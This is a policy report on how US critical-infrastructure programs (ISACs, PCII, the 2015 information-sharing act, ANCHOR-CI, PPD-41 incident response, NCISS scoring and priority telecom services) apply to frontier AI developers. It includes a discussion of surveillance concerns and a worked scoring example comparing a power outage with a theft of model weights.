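Each center sets its own membership rules and fees, and government support can change. The center for state and local governments provided free services until it moved to paid membership in October 2025, according to IT Brew. A frontier AI developer can apply to join IT-ISAC, the information technology industry's center, without any federal decision about AI.

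The Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan proposed a separate AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC). DHS would lead it, working with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the White House cyber office. The AI-ISAC would share information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure sectors, including with hospitals and power companies that use AI, so its work would be much broader than helping a few developers protect their models.

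Progress on the AI information-sharing center was slow. At an industry event in February 2026, Nick Andersen, then a senior CISA official, described an "ongoing policy dialogue" and gave no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). Cybersecurity Dive reported that he also said officials wanted to "get that relationship right". The government does not appear to have announced the center's opening by December 2026.

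The International Association of Certified ISAOs, a private body, launched its own "AI-ISAC" at Kennedy Space Center in October 2025, according to EIN Presswire's *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025). It is separate from the federal plan, so a developer that receives an invitation from an "AI-ISAC" should check who sent it.

The administration has also weakened CISA's position in AI policy. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reports that the White House left CISA out of the task force. Experts told him this could make it harder for the task force to work with infrastructure operators. CISA already has relationships with the existing centers, and a new center would need a relationship with CISA too.

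Companies also have a legal reason to be cautious. CNAS (2026), a report from a Washington research institute, notes that the administration's plans for AI security rely heavily on voluntary cooperation under the 2015 information-sharing act. In November, CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reported that the act was due to expire in December 2026. Without its protections, lawyers may advise members to share less.

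Some specialists doubt that AI needs its own information-sharing center. *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, a paper by the industry center IT-ISAC, argues for using existing ones. IT-ISAC has a stake in the matter, since a new center could compete with it for members, but the argument has some merit. Attackers often reach AI companies through stolen passwords and flawed software, and the existing centers already cover both. A power company would also prefer one alert about an AI-assisted attack to two slightly different ones.

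A separate center would be more useful for threats that only AI developers face, such as repeated attempts to copy model weights or recruit researchers from several companies. If three developers reported similar attempts to recruit their staff, the center could recognize a campaign that each company had mistaken for an isolated case. This would require direct competitors to tell each other about their security failures. They might be more willing to do that in a small group of developers than in a center open to every industry that uses AI.

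## Coordinating councils and legal protection for shared information

Government agencies can warn other companies about an attack only if the victim reports it, and the victim's lawyers often advise against it. Congress has passed two laws that reduce the legal risk, and DHS runs a system of councils where companies and officials can talk in private. A frontier AI developer can already use much of this without any designation.

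### Why companies hold back

Suppose a frontier AI developer discovers that someone used a contractor's stolen password to copy part of a model. Its security team wants to tell CISA how the intruder got in, and to warn two rival developers that use the same contractor. The company's lawyers could raise five concerns:

- **Public records requests.** Under the Freedom of Information Act, anyone can ask a federal agency for its records. The law has an exemption for confidential business information, but the agency or a court decides whether it applies.
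- **Open meetings.** When an agency sets up or manages a group to get its collective advice, the Federal Advisory Committee Act normally gives the public a chance to know about the meetings and take part in them, as the Department of Commerce's *Federal Advisory Committees* explains. Companies won't discuss an unfixed flaw in front of an audience.
- **Antitrust.** Rivals who compare notes about a shared supplier could face accusations of collusion.
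- **Lawsuits.** A shareholder could use the report as evidence that the company knew its security was weak, and the contractor could sue over what the report revealed about it.
- **Regulators.** An agency might open an investigation based on what the company volunteered.

No single protection covers all of these. The table compares Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (PCII), a DHS program for confidential submissions, with the 2015 information-sharing act and the exemption DHS gave its ANCHOR-CI councils.

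| Concern | PCII | 2015 information-sharing act | ANCHOR-CI exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public records requests | Protects the submission from federal, state and local requests | Protects threat information shared with the government | No protection |
| Open meetings | Submitting information doesn't trigger the open-meeting law | No protection | Lets councils meet in private |
| Antitrust | No protection | Covers exchanges of threat information between companies | No protection |
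| Lawsuits | Keeps the submission itself out of civil cases | Blocks lawsuits over the act of sharing | No protection |
| Regulators | Bars regulatory use of the submission | Bars enforcement against lawful activity based on what a company shared | No protection |

### Protected Critical Infrastructure Information

Congress created PCII in the Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002, and CISA runs the program. It covers information about the security of critical infrastructure that isn't normally public, such as a site's weak points, a past attack or a recovery plan. Submissions must be voluntary, so a company can't use PCII to shield a report that DHS has used its legal powers to demand. Sending a document to CISA also doesn't satisfy a duty to give it to another agency.

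The company sends the material to CISA's program office or gives it to a protective security advisor during a survey. It attaches a statement, in wording set by the law, that it expects the material to be protected from disclosure, and it certifies that the information isn't normally public. If it first shared the information orally, it has to follow up in writing.

CISA treats submitted material as protected from the moment it arrives, while staff check whether it qualifies. They then mark it and give it a tracking number. Only trained people who need the information for their work may see it, and an official who knowingly leaks it can face up to a year in prison.

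When a company submits protected information, federal agencies can't release it under the Freedom of Information Act, and state and local agencies can't release it under their own records laws. If the company submitted it in good faith, nobody can use it directly in a civil lawsuit without the company's written consent. Officials can still use it to investigate or prosecute a crime, and can give it to Congress or GAO. They can also base a public warning on it if they leave out details that would identify the company.

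PCII protects the submission but not the underlying facts. If a shareholder sues the developer and obtains its internal emails about the stolen password, the developer can't keep those emails out of court by citing its PCII submission. A regulator can likewise use anything it collects under its own powers.

Legal protection also doesn't stop anyone from stealing the information. In January 2024, intruders broke into a CISA system that held chemical plants' security plans. CISA reported no evidence that they had copied the plans, but the incident is a good reason for a developer to withhold details that CISA doesn't need, such as exactly where it stores its model weights.

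### The 2015 information-sharing act

PCII protects information that companies share with DHS, and the 2015 information-sharing act also covers information they share with each other. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) describes the act as a voluntary structure for exchanges with the government and among private companies, including through ISACs.

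The act applies to cyber threat indicators and defensive measures. Cyber threat indicators are the technical signs of an attack, such as the internet address of the attacker's server or a description of the flaw the attack exploits. Defensive measures are ways of detecting or blocking the attack. The developer in the example could tell its rivals which of the contractor's accounts the intruder used and how to spot the same activity, but the act wouldn't protect a general conversation about the contractor's finances.

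Courts must dismiss a lawsuit against a company for sharing this information if the company followed the act's rules. When reporting to the federal government, the company generally has to use the system that DHS runs for this purpose. If it emails an FBI agent instead, it may lose its protection from lawsuits, though the act's other protections still apply. Customers can still sue over the breach itself, because the protection from lawsuits covers only the sharing.

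The American Public Power Association, which represents publicly owned utilities, lists antitrust protection among the benefits of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. This protection lets rivals exchange threat information and help each other respond. An agreement among AI developers to stop using a contractor would carry more antitrust risk, since it goes beyond sharing information. Companies also keep the confidentiality of legal advice when they share. The law firm Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026* adds that the act protects companies that monitor networks for threats.

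The act covers all private companies, whatever their sector, so designating AI as a critical infrastructure sector would not change who can use it.

### Two lapses and another deadline

Congress gave the act a ten-year life, which ended on September 30, 2025. On November 12, the bill that reopened the government after a shutdown restored the act through January 30, 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through January 2026*. The act lapsed again for a few days before President Trump signed another extension on February 3, which ran to September 30, 2026 and applied retroactively from the original expiry date, according to the legal commentary *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*. Congress has since extended the act through December 11, 2026.

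The act was therefore in force at the start of December 2026. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026), published on November 23, still gave December 11 as the expiry date. After that date, the act will protect companies' new sharing only if Congress renews it.

Denis Calderone, a security executive, said in *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended* (Alger, 2026) that some organizations paused their sharing programs during the short 2025 lapse until they could confirm that the protections were back. Retroactive renewal protects companies that kept sharing, but during a lapse their lawyers can't know whether Congress will make the renewal retroactive.

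A coalition of 35 business associations wants Congress to keep a provision in the House's annual defense bill that would extend the act through 2035, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The provision would also add definitions of AI and critical infrastructure to the act, but these would not by themselves make AI a critical infrastructure sector.

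Long-term renewal is stalled in the Senate. A vote to begin debate on the Senate's version of the defense bill failed in July, 50 to 46, for reasons unrelated to information sharing. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the homeland security committee, also insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech. Another short extension is possible because government funding runs out on the same day as the law. The Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) says Congress might pass temporary funding into January or March 2027 and attach extensions of other expiring laws.

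If the act lapses, information that companies have already shared keeps its protection. PCII has no expiry date, so the developer could still report the stolen password to CISA confidentially. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Expires* (2025) notes that a lapse doesn't affect CISA's core legal powers. Warning rivals would be riskier for the developer, because PCII doesn't cover direct exchanges between companies or provide antitrust protection.

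### The advisory council that ended in 2025

Threat indicators are useful for urgent technical warnings. Companies and agencies also need to discuss less urgent problems, such as what would happen if a major cloud provider failed. For nearly two decades, they did this through the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC).

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) announced the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) in March 2006. Its purposes included planning, coordination and the implementation of security programs (DHS, *Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council*, 2006). Each sector had a coordinating council of companies and trade associations, and a matching council of government agencies. CIPAC gave the two councils a legal way to meet and agree on advice in private.

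DHS could do this because section 871 of the Homeland Security Act lets its Secretary exempt advisory committees from the open-meeting law. In CyberScoop's *ANCHOR-CI could fix 20 years of broken government-industry collaboration*, a former CISA employee says people often wrongly believe that CIPAC's records were also exempt from the Freedom of Information Act. A company that shared a sensitive document at a meeting still needed PCII or another exemption to protect it from disclosure.

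DHS announced the renewal of CIPAC's charter in November 2024 (CISA, *Notice of the Renewal of the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council Charter*, 2024). About four months later, Kristi Noem, then the homeland security secretary, ended the council. According to Smart Cities Dive, the administration gave little explanation beyond vague statements that CIPAC was not flexible enough for current threats.

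A company could still speak to CISA on its own, because the open-meeting law concerns groups that give collective advice. CISA, the Energy Department and the NSA also kept other forums for working with companies. But the coordinating councils for all 16 sectors had lost their legal route to advising the government together, and some sectors cut back their cooperation. FDD's *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026) reports that the oil and gas sector stopped giving the government the findings of its cyber working group. Industry representatives said that several sectors had stopped discussing some sensitive issues with officials. Nobody appears to have measured whether attacks did more damage as a result of the closure.

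Some companies have organized without the government. In February 2026, JPMorganChase, AT&T, Southern Company and others launched the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, a nonprofit that coordinates across finance, energy and communications. The alliance can help its members plan for a crisis together, but it can't replace meetings with officials who know what foreign hackers are doing.

### ANCHOR-CI

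DHS published the notice creating the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI) in the Federal Register on July 1, 2026. The notice sets out four types of councils, which advise the Secretary of Homeland Security through CISA's director.

| Council type | Purpose | Possible place for an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Sector | Work within one designated critical infrastructure sector | The information technology council |
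| Cross-sector | Threats and dependencies that affect several sectors | A council on AI threats |
| Industry | Industries that span several sectors | A council for AI developers or data center operators |
| Regional | Risks in one part of the country | A council in a region with many data centers |

The last column lists possibilities, since the notice doesn't reserve a place for AI companies. In CyberScoop, the former CISA employee suggests AI threats as a subject for a cross-sector council. Kelly Rae Murray, another former CISA official, notes in HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI* that data center operators and advanced technology firms had no obvious place in the old system. Industry councils could give them one without a new sector.

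The largest change is who chooses the members. Under CIPAC, industries picked their own representatives, and some sectors' rules made it hard for newcomers to join. The agencies that lead each sector can now recommend members, but CISA's director decides and can appoint additional people. FDD argues that this could help CISA bring the right companies together quickly. Murray warns that closer government control could make the councils less independent and their discussions less candid. A frontier AI developer would no longer need its competitors' approval to get a seat, but the director could later remove it.

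This power probably explains Matt Hayden's statement to CyberScoop that the director can add individual companies to existing sectors. Published accounts of the notice describe control over council seats, not a power to classify a company as part of a sector. Hayden is right in practice, because the director could put an AI developer on the information technology council. That would let the developer take part in the sector's discussions, but it would not make AI a critical infrastructure sector or put the company on a priority list for services.

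The notice exempts ANCHOR-CI from the open-meeting law, citing the sensitivity of the subject. People disagree about whether ANCHOR-CI matches CIPAC's other protections. Smart Cities Dive reports that CIPAC had liability protections that ANCHOR-CI lacks, and Errol Weiss, Health-ISAC's security chief, said companies had counted on CIPAC's legal protections. FDD says ANCHOR-CI keeps them. They probably disagree because they use "legal protections" loosely. Section 871 doesn't protect companies from lawsuits, so neither CIPAC nor ANCHOR-CI could have done so on that basis alone. Companies' liability protection came from other laws, mainly the 2015 information-sharing act, whose lapses would have added to their unease.

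ANCHOR-CI has an initial term of two years, and the Secretary can renew it any number of times. The limit comes from section 871 and also applied to CIPAC. Jennifer Lyn Walker of WaterISAC told Smart Cities Dive that the limited terms concerned her, but CIPAC's end shows that companies have more reason to worry about a Secretary closing the councils early.

Murray notes that the notice leaves out the rules on ethics, meetings and recordkeeping that were in CIPAC's charter, and she expects them to appear in later bylaws. CISA still has to decide which councils to create first. Otherwise, a company with offices in several states could be invited to more meetings than its staff can attend.

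### Protections available without designation

While the 2015 act remains in force, the developer whose password was stolen can use the act to send the technical details to DHS and warn its rivals.

PCII protection is less certain, because the information has to concern the security of critical infrastructure or a "protected system". The 2002 law uses the general definition of critical infrastructure and doesn't refer to the list of sectors. Its broad definition of protected systems includes computer systems and software that directly or indirectly affect whether a critical infrastructure facility can keep working. If a hospital network or power company relies on the developer's models, a report about the servers that run them should qualify.

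A report about the theft of an unreleased research model would be harder to qualify for legal protection, because no hospital or other essential service depends on the model. The developer could argue that thieves might use the model to attack infrastructure, or that the weakness that allowed the theft also exposes the servers its customers use. Designating AI as a critical infrastructure sector would make these arguments easier and might encourage lawyers to approve a submission sooner. The developer would still have to show that each submission met the legal test.

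Council membership depends on CISA. Under the notice, councils can include organizations with direct responsibility for cybersecurity as well as infrastructure owners, so a developer can ask to join before the president makes any decision about AI. Designating AI as a sector would strengthen the developer's case and could lead to a council specifically for AI.

PCII and the 2015 act protect voluntary sharing. CISA's separate rule requiring incident reports was still pending in late September 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules*.

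### The surveillance objection

Critics of AI companies worry instead about surveillance. Boguslaw (2026) argues in *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters*, an article in The American Prospect, that designation would lead AI companies and federal law enforcement to exchange more information about US citizens. His sources told him that designation would largely serve to increase surveillance of people who criticize AI.

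Some monitoring already takes place without designation. Attack of the Fanboy's *US law enforcement has one domestic target in sight* gives a second-hand account of more than 1,000 pages of reports from DHS, the FBI and fusion centers, which pass intelligence between federal agencies and local police. Some of the reports warn about "anti-technology extremists", and fusion centers have been collecting information about perceived threats to data centers. Boguslaw's *Private Intelligence Firms Are Selling Dossiers on AI and Data Center Critics* (2026) covers private monitoring. His *Anthropic Is Building a Predictive Surveillance System to Monitor Activists* (2026) makes a similar claim about one developer, based on its new hires and comments in interviews. These accounts suggest that surveillance does not require designation, but they also make it more plausible that officials would use new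 channels for surveillance.

The 2015 act is poorly suited to sharing information about critics. It covers threats to computer systems, and its definition of a cyber threat excludes actions that the First Amendment protects, such as marching outside a data center or publishing a hostile article. Before sharing, a company must remove information that it knows identifies a particular person and isn't directly related to the threat. A developer that sent DHS a list of protesters would be acting outside the act and wouldn't have its protection from lawsuits.

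The government can use information it receives under the act for some purposes beyond cybersecurity, including responding to a specific threat of death, serious injury or serious economic harm. Economic harm is the most open to broad interpretation. An official might, for example, apply it to a campaign that delays an expensive data center. But the company would first need a genuine cyber threat to report.

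The other protections have weaker limits. PCII covers threats of physical attack and has no exclusion for protected speech. If a developer told DHS that a local activist might sabotage a substation, and CISA accepted the report as PCII, the activist couldn't obtain it through a public records request. The law bars officials from using PCII for unrelated purposes, but the activist would be unlikely to find out if they did. ANCHOR-CI also brings police and intelligence officials into closed meetings with companies to review "the current threat environment", a phrase broad enough to include protests.

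The Privacy Act of 1974 also restricts the records federal agencies may keep about how citizens and permanent residents exercise their First Amendment rights, with an exception for authorized law enforcement work. It does not stop a private company from compiling its own file on a critic or calling the FBI about them.

Industry groups' public statements concern security. The business coalition's letter asks for faster exchange of information about cyberattacks. Americans for Responsible Innovation, whose case for designation Boguslaw criticizes, emphasizes the theft of model weights and other industries' reliance on AI. BSA, a software trade group, welcomed ANCHOR-CI partly because it would improve the sharing of "cyber and physical threat information". Companies should report a bomb threat, but that phrase could also cover the names of people who spoke against a data center at a town meeting,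 which companies shouldn't report.

Public statements can't rule out other motives, and no one outside The American Prospect can check what its unnamed sources said. The claim that surveillance is the main purpose of designation therefore lacks strong public evidence. The risk that designation would increase surveillance is more credible. Designation wouldn't remove the legal limits on sharing, but officials could use it to justify collecting more information about opponents of AI companies, and a new council would give officials more contact with those companies. CISA could reduce the risk by adding a rule to ANCHOR-CI's bylaws that bars members and officials from sharing information about named people unless it concerns a specific threat of violence, sabotage or another crime.

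## Incident response and priority communications

When an attack succeeds, a company needs people who can find the intruder, block the way in and get its systems working again. CISA and the FBI offer some of this help for free, but the company still runs its own recovery, usually with a private firm.

### Who does what

In July 2016 President Obama divided federal incident response among agencies. The White House's *Presidential Policy Directive* (2016), usually called PPD-41, describes three kinds of work that should happen at the same time.

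CISA leads asset response, which is help for the victim. Technicians advise on how to limit the damage and fix the weakness, and they look for other organizations that may have the same one. The FBI leads threat response, which is the investigation. Agents collect evidence, identify who is responsible, look for other victims and try to disrupt the attackers. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence leads intelligence support. Analysts, whom the company may never meet, study what spy agencies know about the attackers and share it with the responders.

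An official message quoted in Government Technology's *Presidential Policy Directive PPD-41 United States Cyber Incident Coordination* compares a cyber incident to arson, with asset responders as the firefighters and threat responders as the people looking for the arsonist. The two jobs can conflict, for example when a technician wants to wipe an infected server and put it back into service but an agent wants to copy its memory first. PPD-41 tells agencies to weigh the investigation against the victim's need to return to normal quickly, and leaves the people involved to decide the balance.

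A private company has to handle customers, journalists, legal duties and lost income itself, because the government typically plays no part in these. Federal responders generally let the company decide when to tell other firms and the public.

The directive's principles cover every cyber incident, but its formal arrangements are for significant ones, meaning those likely to cause demonstrable harm to national security, foreign relations, the economy, public confidence, civil liberties, or public health and safety. For these, agencies can form a Cyber Unified Coordination Group, which brings the three lead agencies together and can include companies. They formed one in December 2020, after Russian intelligence officers used software from SolarWinds to enter government networks.

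Agencies must form a coordination group when a significant cyber incident hits an owner that Homeland Security has identified as running infrastructure where such an incident could be catastrophic for a region or the country. For other victims, senior White House officials can order a group, or two participating agencies can request one. Because the automatic rule covers only owners that Homeland Security has individually identified, making AI a critical infrastructure sector wouldn't bring every AI developer under it.

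### Whether the directive still governs

PPD-41 was probably still in force in December 2026, though the evidence is indirect. Presidential directives normally stay in force until a president revokes or replaces them, and PPD-41 has already outlasted some of the offices it relied on. For example, under the White House's *Annex to the Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016), the president's cybersecurity coordinator or "an equivalent successor" chairs the group that sets policy during a significant incident. The first Trump administration abolished the coordinator's post in 2018.

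CISA's *NCIRP Update Public Comment Draft* (2025), a proposed revision of the national plan for cyber incidents, kept the same basic approach. Officials would assess whether an incident was significant, help the victim recover, and carry out the law enforcement and intelligence work needed to hold the attackers accountable. But the draft dates from the end of the Biden administration. In August 2025 the Director of National Intelligence announced plans to scale back the center that PPD-41 puts in charge of intelligence support, and the White House's November 2026 plan to reorganize its cyber staff could change the coordinating bodies again.

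PPD-41 states that it doesn't alter any agency's legal powers. If it were repealed, CISA could still assist companies under section 659 of title 6, and the FBI could still investigate computer crimes. But agencies would no longer be instructed to notify each other quickly or required to form a coordination group for certain owners, so a company might have to explain its problem to several agencies separately.

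### From the first call to the handover

A company can report an incident to CISA online or by phone, or call its local FBI office. The company doesn't need to be critical infrastructure. In a 2026 filing, CISA says "anyone or any entity in the public" may use its website to report incidents. Under PPD-41, the first agency to learn of an incident should quickly notify the others, so a company that calls the FBI shouldn't lose its chance of help from CISA.

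The first report should cover a few basic facts, which CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines* list:

- how far the incident has disrupted services
- what kind of information the attackers took or damaged
- how much time and outside help recovery will need
- when the company first detected the activity
- how many systems, records and users it affects
- where in the network it took place
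- whom to contact

The company should also include how the attackers got in, if it knows, any technical traces, and the steps it has already taken, but it shouldn't delay the report to gather these details. Federal agencies must report within an hour, and CISA promises them a tracking number and a risk rating within another hour. The guidelines don't commit CISA to the same response for companies, which report voluntarily. CISA's pending rule under a 2022 law would require many critical infrastructure companies to report serious incidents.

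Reporting an incident doesn't give CISA permission to enter the company's network. If the company wants CISA's help there, it requests technical assistance and agrees on what CISA's staff may examine. Lawyers should review this agreement before an emergency, because negotiating it while an intruder is active could delay that help by a day.

CISA then decides whether to accept the request and how much help to offer. Remote help can include analyzing a suspicious file, reviewing records of network activity or comparing the attack with others CISA has seen. For a more serious case, CISA can send a hunt and incident response team to look for the intruder on site.

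The FBI decides for itself whether to respond. The *2024 Report on the Cybersecurity Posture of the United States* (2024) describes a Cyber Action Team and specialist squads in field offices that can deploy within hours after a major incident. They provide investigative support, so a company shouldn't expect them to rebuild its servers. But an investigation can speed up recovery. In 2022, agents secretly entered the network of the Hive ransomware gang and gave its victims the keys to unlock their data.

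The company and the private responders it hires do most of the repair work. Federal staff can tell them which accounts the intruder used and which servers to check, but the company needs people who will stay for weeks to replace equipment, reset passwords and test backups. *Senate Report 117-257* defines asset response as including "voluntary technical and advisory assistance", and neither side has to continue it until every machine is clean. The FBI may keep investigating long after CISA has left, and may ask the private responders for their evidence.

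A frontier AI developer should hire a private firm before an incident and also call federal agencies when one occurs. The firm's contract can guarantee how soon its staff will arrive, while CISA offers no such guarantee. The FBI and CISA may have information the firm lacks about other victims or the attackers' next move.

### How CISA ranks incidents

CISA can't send a team to every victim, so it uses the National Cyber Incident Scoring System (NCISS) to decide which incidents are most urgent. NCISS covers private companies as well as government agencies. Andy Su's 2018 IBM guide, *Use IBM Resilient Incident Response Platform for Cyber Incident Risk Assessment*, describes the system's purpose as ranking incidents for limited response resources and shows how a company can use the same method on its own network.

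The score combines eight categories. The victim can report the first four, while CISA determines the last three itself.

| Category | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Functional impact | How far the incident disrupts the victim's services |
| Information impact | The kind of data lost, stolen or damaged |
| Recoverability | How predictable recovery is, and how much extra help it needs |
| Location of observed activity | How close the intruder came to the most critical systems |
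| Observed activity | How far the attack progressed |
| Actor characterization | What type of attacker is responsible |
| Cross-sector dependency | How much other critical infrastructure sectors rely on the victim |
| Potential impact | The national effect if the victim's services stopped completely |

Each category has a weight, and each possible answer has a score. An analyst multiplies each answer's score by the category's weight and adds up the results, as *Cyber Incident Classification in the OSCE Region* explains. The total is then converted to a scale from 0 to 100:

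Score = 100 × (total − lowest possible total) ÷ (highest possible total − lowest possible total)

If every answer already runs from 0 to 100, this is simply a weighted average.

The score places the incident at one of seven levels, from a negligible event to an emergency. A "high" incident is likely to have a demonstrable impact on matters such as public safety or national security, which closely matches PPD-41's test for a significant incident. An emergency poses an imminent threat to wide-scale critical infrastructure services, the stability of the national government or people's lives. The level affects how urgently CISA acts, what help it has approved in advance and whether it alerts senior officials.

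Critical infrastructure affects the score mainly through the categories for cross-sector dependency and potential impact. No category covers whether the victim itself belongs to a designated critical infrastructure sector. A company outside every sector could therefore score high if hospitals and banks relied on it, while a small company in a designated sector could score low on both categories. The definition of an emergency also refers to critical infrastructure services at risk, whoever the victim is.

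### An outage and a theft

Two hypothetical incidents show how the formula treats different kinds of harm. In the first, intruders reach the control systems of a regional power company and cut off a city's electricity for a day. In the second, someone copies a frontier AI developer's model weights. No service stops, and the developer finds out a month later.

CISA's real weights are not public. US-CERT's *NCISS Incident Scoring Demo* uses the agency's method, but states that its weights and answers are "notional" and differ from the internal ones. The examples below therefore rest on assumptions. They first weight all eight categories equally. For functional impact, information impact, recoverability and location, the possible answers are spaced evenly from 0 to 100 in the order the guidelines list them. Both attacks reached their final stage, so both get 100 for observed activity. The scores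 for attacker type, dependency and potential impact are estimates.

Each incident has a low and a high score, as if two reasonable analysts had read the same report.

| Category | Outage, low | Outage, high | Theft, low | Theft, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional impact | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Information impact | 0 | 14 | 43 | 71 |
| Recoverability | 0 | 33 | 0 | 100 |
| Location | 83 | 83 | 17 | 83 |
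| Observed activity | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Attacker type | 50 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Cross-sector dependency | 75 | 100 | 25 | 50 |
| Potential impact | 50 | 75 | 25 | 50 |
| **Score with equal weights** | **57** | **76** | **33** | **69** |

The analysts agree on most of what happened at the power company, including that the electricity went off and that the intruders were in a critical system. They disagree mainly about who did it and how much the country depends on this utility, and their scores differ by nearly 20 points.

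The theft scores differ by more than 35 points because the categories don't fit theft well. Recoverability makes the largest difference. One analyst could say there is nothing to recover from, since every server still works, while the other could say recovery is impossible, since the developer can't get the stolen copy back. The guidelines offer some support for the second view. Their example of an unrecoverable incident is sensitive data stolen and posted publicly, although a spy would keep the weights private.

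The analysts also disagree about how to classify the stolen information. The guidelines list intellectual property and trade secrets under "proprietary information breach", which ranks fourth of eight, but an analyst who considered the model a critical system could choose "critical systems data breach", which ranks sixth. This disagreement also affects the location score, because the servers that store the weights could count as part of the business network or as critical systems.

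With equal weights, a theft with the high score would rank ahead of an outage with the low one. If CISA cared most about keeping services running, and gave double weight to functional impact, cross-sector dependency and potential impact, the outage would score between 62 and 80 and the theft between 28 and 59. The outage would then rank first even if the more worried analyst scored the theft and the calmer analyst scored the outage.

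Neither calculation directly measures what the thief later does with the model, which is the most serious possible consequence of the theft. Potential impact covers only the effect of the victim's services stopping. If a foreign government used the model to attack American companies a year later, CISA would score those attacks separately. An analyst could reflect some of this concern by giving a foreign intelligence service a high score as an attacker, but the formula has no category for future misuse.

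Designation would affect the theft's score only if it changed how analysts judged the developer's importance. For example, a new lead agency might find that power companies and hospitals relied heavily on the developer's models. If that raised both cross-sector dependency and potential impact by 25 points, the total would rise by about six points with equal weights, or nine with the doubled weights. That increase could matter when two incidents have similar scores, but the analyst's choice on recoverability alone can change the total by more than 12 points with equal weights.

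*Categorizing and Assessing the Severity of Disruptive Cyber Events* (2019) argues that PPD-41 gave officials no standard way to rank incidents on its separate severity scale, which runs from 0 to 5. It adds that if officials have to make a fresh judgment each time, confusion will slow their response to major incidents. The scoring system makes analysts consider the same categories every time, but they still choose the answers, and CISA still chooses the weights.

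A developer can influence the score through the facts it reports. If it reports only that it "lost some proprietary files", the incident is likely to get a low rating. It would do better to report that someone copied a complete model, that it can't undo the theft, and which critical services use the same servers. It should also include any evidence of a foreign government's involvement, because CISA will decide how to rate the attacker.

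### Federal capacity and private firms

A high score can move a company up the queue, but it doesn't increase the number of responders. In March 2024, GAO reported that CISA had four employees and five contractors to hunt for threats and respond to incidents involving industrial control systems. Officials told the auditors that this was too few to handle significant attacks in several places at once. CISA's total response staff is larger, but these figures predate the agency's staff losses.

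Private firms work on a much larger scale. Unit 42, the incident response business of the security company Palo Alto Networks, said it responded to more than 500 major cyberattacks in 2024, and it has many competitors. That figure includes remote work and clients outside the United States, so it can't be compared directly with the number of companies CISA visits. Still, the difference in scale suggests why federal teams can't be the normal source of help for American businesses.

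A widespread attack could also leave private response firms with more clients than they can serve at once, and they would first help those that had paid for guaranteed service. A rural hospital without such a contract may have only CISA to ask, so CISA has good reason to help it before a large AI developer when both need the same kind of technical work. The developer has a stronger claim to help it can't buy, such as classified intelligence about the attacker.

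### The Cyber Response and Recovery Fund

Congress created the Cyber Response and Recovery Fund in the November 2021 infrastructure law for incidents too large for CISA's ordinary budget. The fund received $100 million over five years. The *Domestic Security* title of the U.S. Code allows spending on response and recovery for private companies as well as governments. The money can pay for technical help, such as hunting for intruders and analyzing malicious software, and for grants to replace damaged equipment or hire technicians. CISA can provide the technical help free or ask to be reimbursed.

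A company that suffers an attack can apply for a grant only once the Secretary of Homeland Security has consulted the National Cyber Director and declared a significant incident. The Secretary must find that the incident has happened or is about to happen, and that other available resources are likely to be insufficient. The definition of a significant incident follows PPD-41's test of demonstrable harm. A declaration lasts up to 120 days, and the Secretary can renew it.

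The $100 million could not cover many large recoveries. If an attack damaged 1,000 organizations and CISA divided all of it equally, each would get $100,000. That might pay a small utility's technicians for a few weeks, but it would make little difference to a frontier AI developer. A developer would also struggle to show that a quiet theft of model weights had exhausted other resources, since the developer could pay for most of the response itself.

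The fund appears never to have been used for a declared incident. Its use would leave a public trace, because Homeland Security must publish a declaration in the Federal Register within 72 hours, although it can't name an affected company there. The department must also report to Congress on how the declaration and any spending affected the response. The legal authority for the fund expires in November 2028 unless Congress extends it.

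Under the law, a declaration depends on how much harm an incident is likely to cause, so designating AI as a critical infrastructure sector would not trigger one. Companies outside the designated sectors can also receive support under a declaration. An attack on an AI developer would qualify more easily if it also stopped services at hundreds of hospitals and banks.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

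Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for developers around the world, suffered an intrusion in July 2026. Like any other company, it could ask CISA for technical help and the FBI to investigate. Many other developers download software and models from its site, and its importance to them would have been relevant to its score.

A coordination group would have been mandatory only if the incident was significant and Homeland Security had already identified Hugging Face as an owner covered by the automatic rule. These rules show what help was available to the company, but not what it requested or received. A timeline of its contacts with CISA and the FBI would be a better test of the federal system, especially if it showed whether anyone came on site and how soon.

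### Priority calls and circuit repairs

During an emergency, responders may also have trouble reaching each other. Phone networks can overload after an earthquake or large power failure, and a damaged cable can cut off a site completely. CISA manages three programs for these problems.

| Program | What it does | Typical cost |
|---|---|---|
| Government Emergency Telecommunications Service (GETS) | Gives calls priority on landline networks | Free to enroll; a carrier may charge for calls |
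| Wireless Priority Service (WPS) | Gives calls priority on mobile networks | Free to enroll; a carrier may charge for use |
| Telecommunications Service Priority (TSP) | Requires carriers to repair or install registered lines before others | Roughly $100 to set up each line, then a few dollars a month |

GETS users dial a special number and enter a personal code, while WPS users add a short prefix to the number they are calling. The network then gives the call a better chance of getting through. Neither program can connect a call over a line that no longer works, so an important site may also need TSP.

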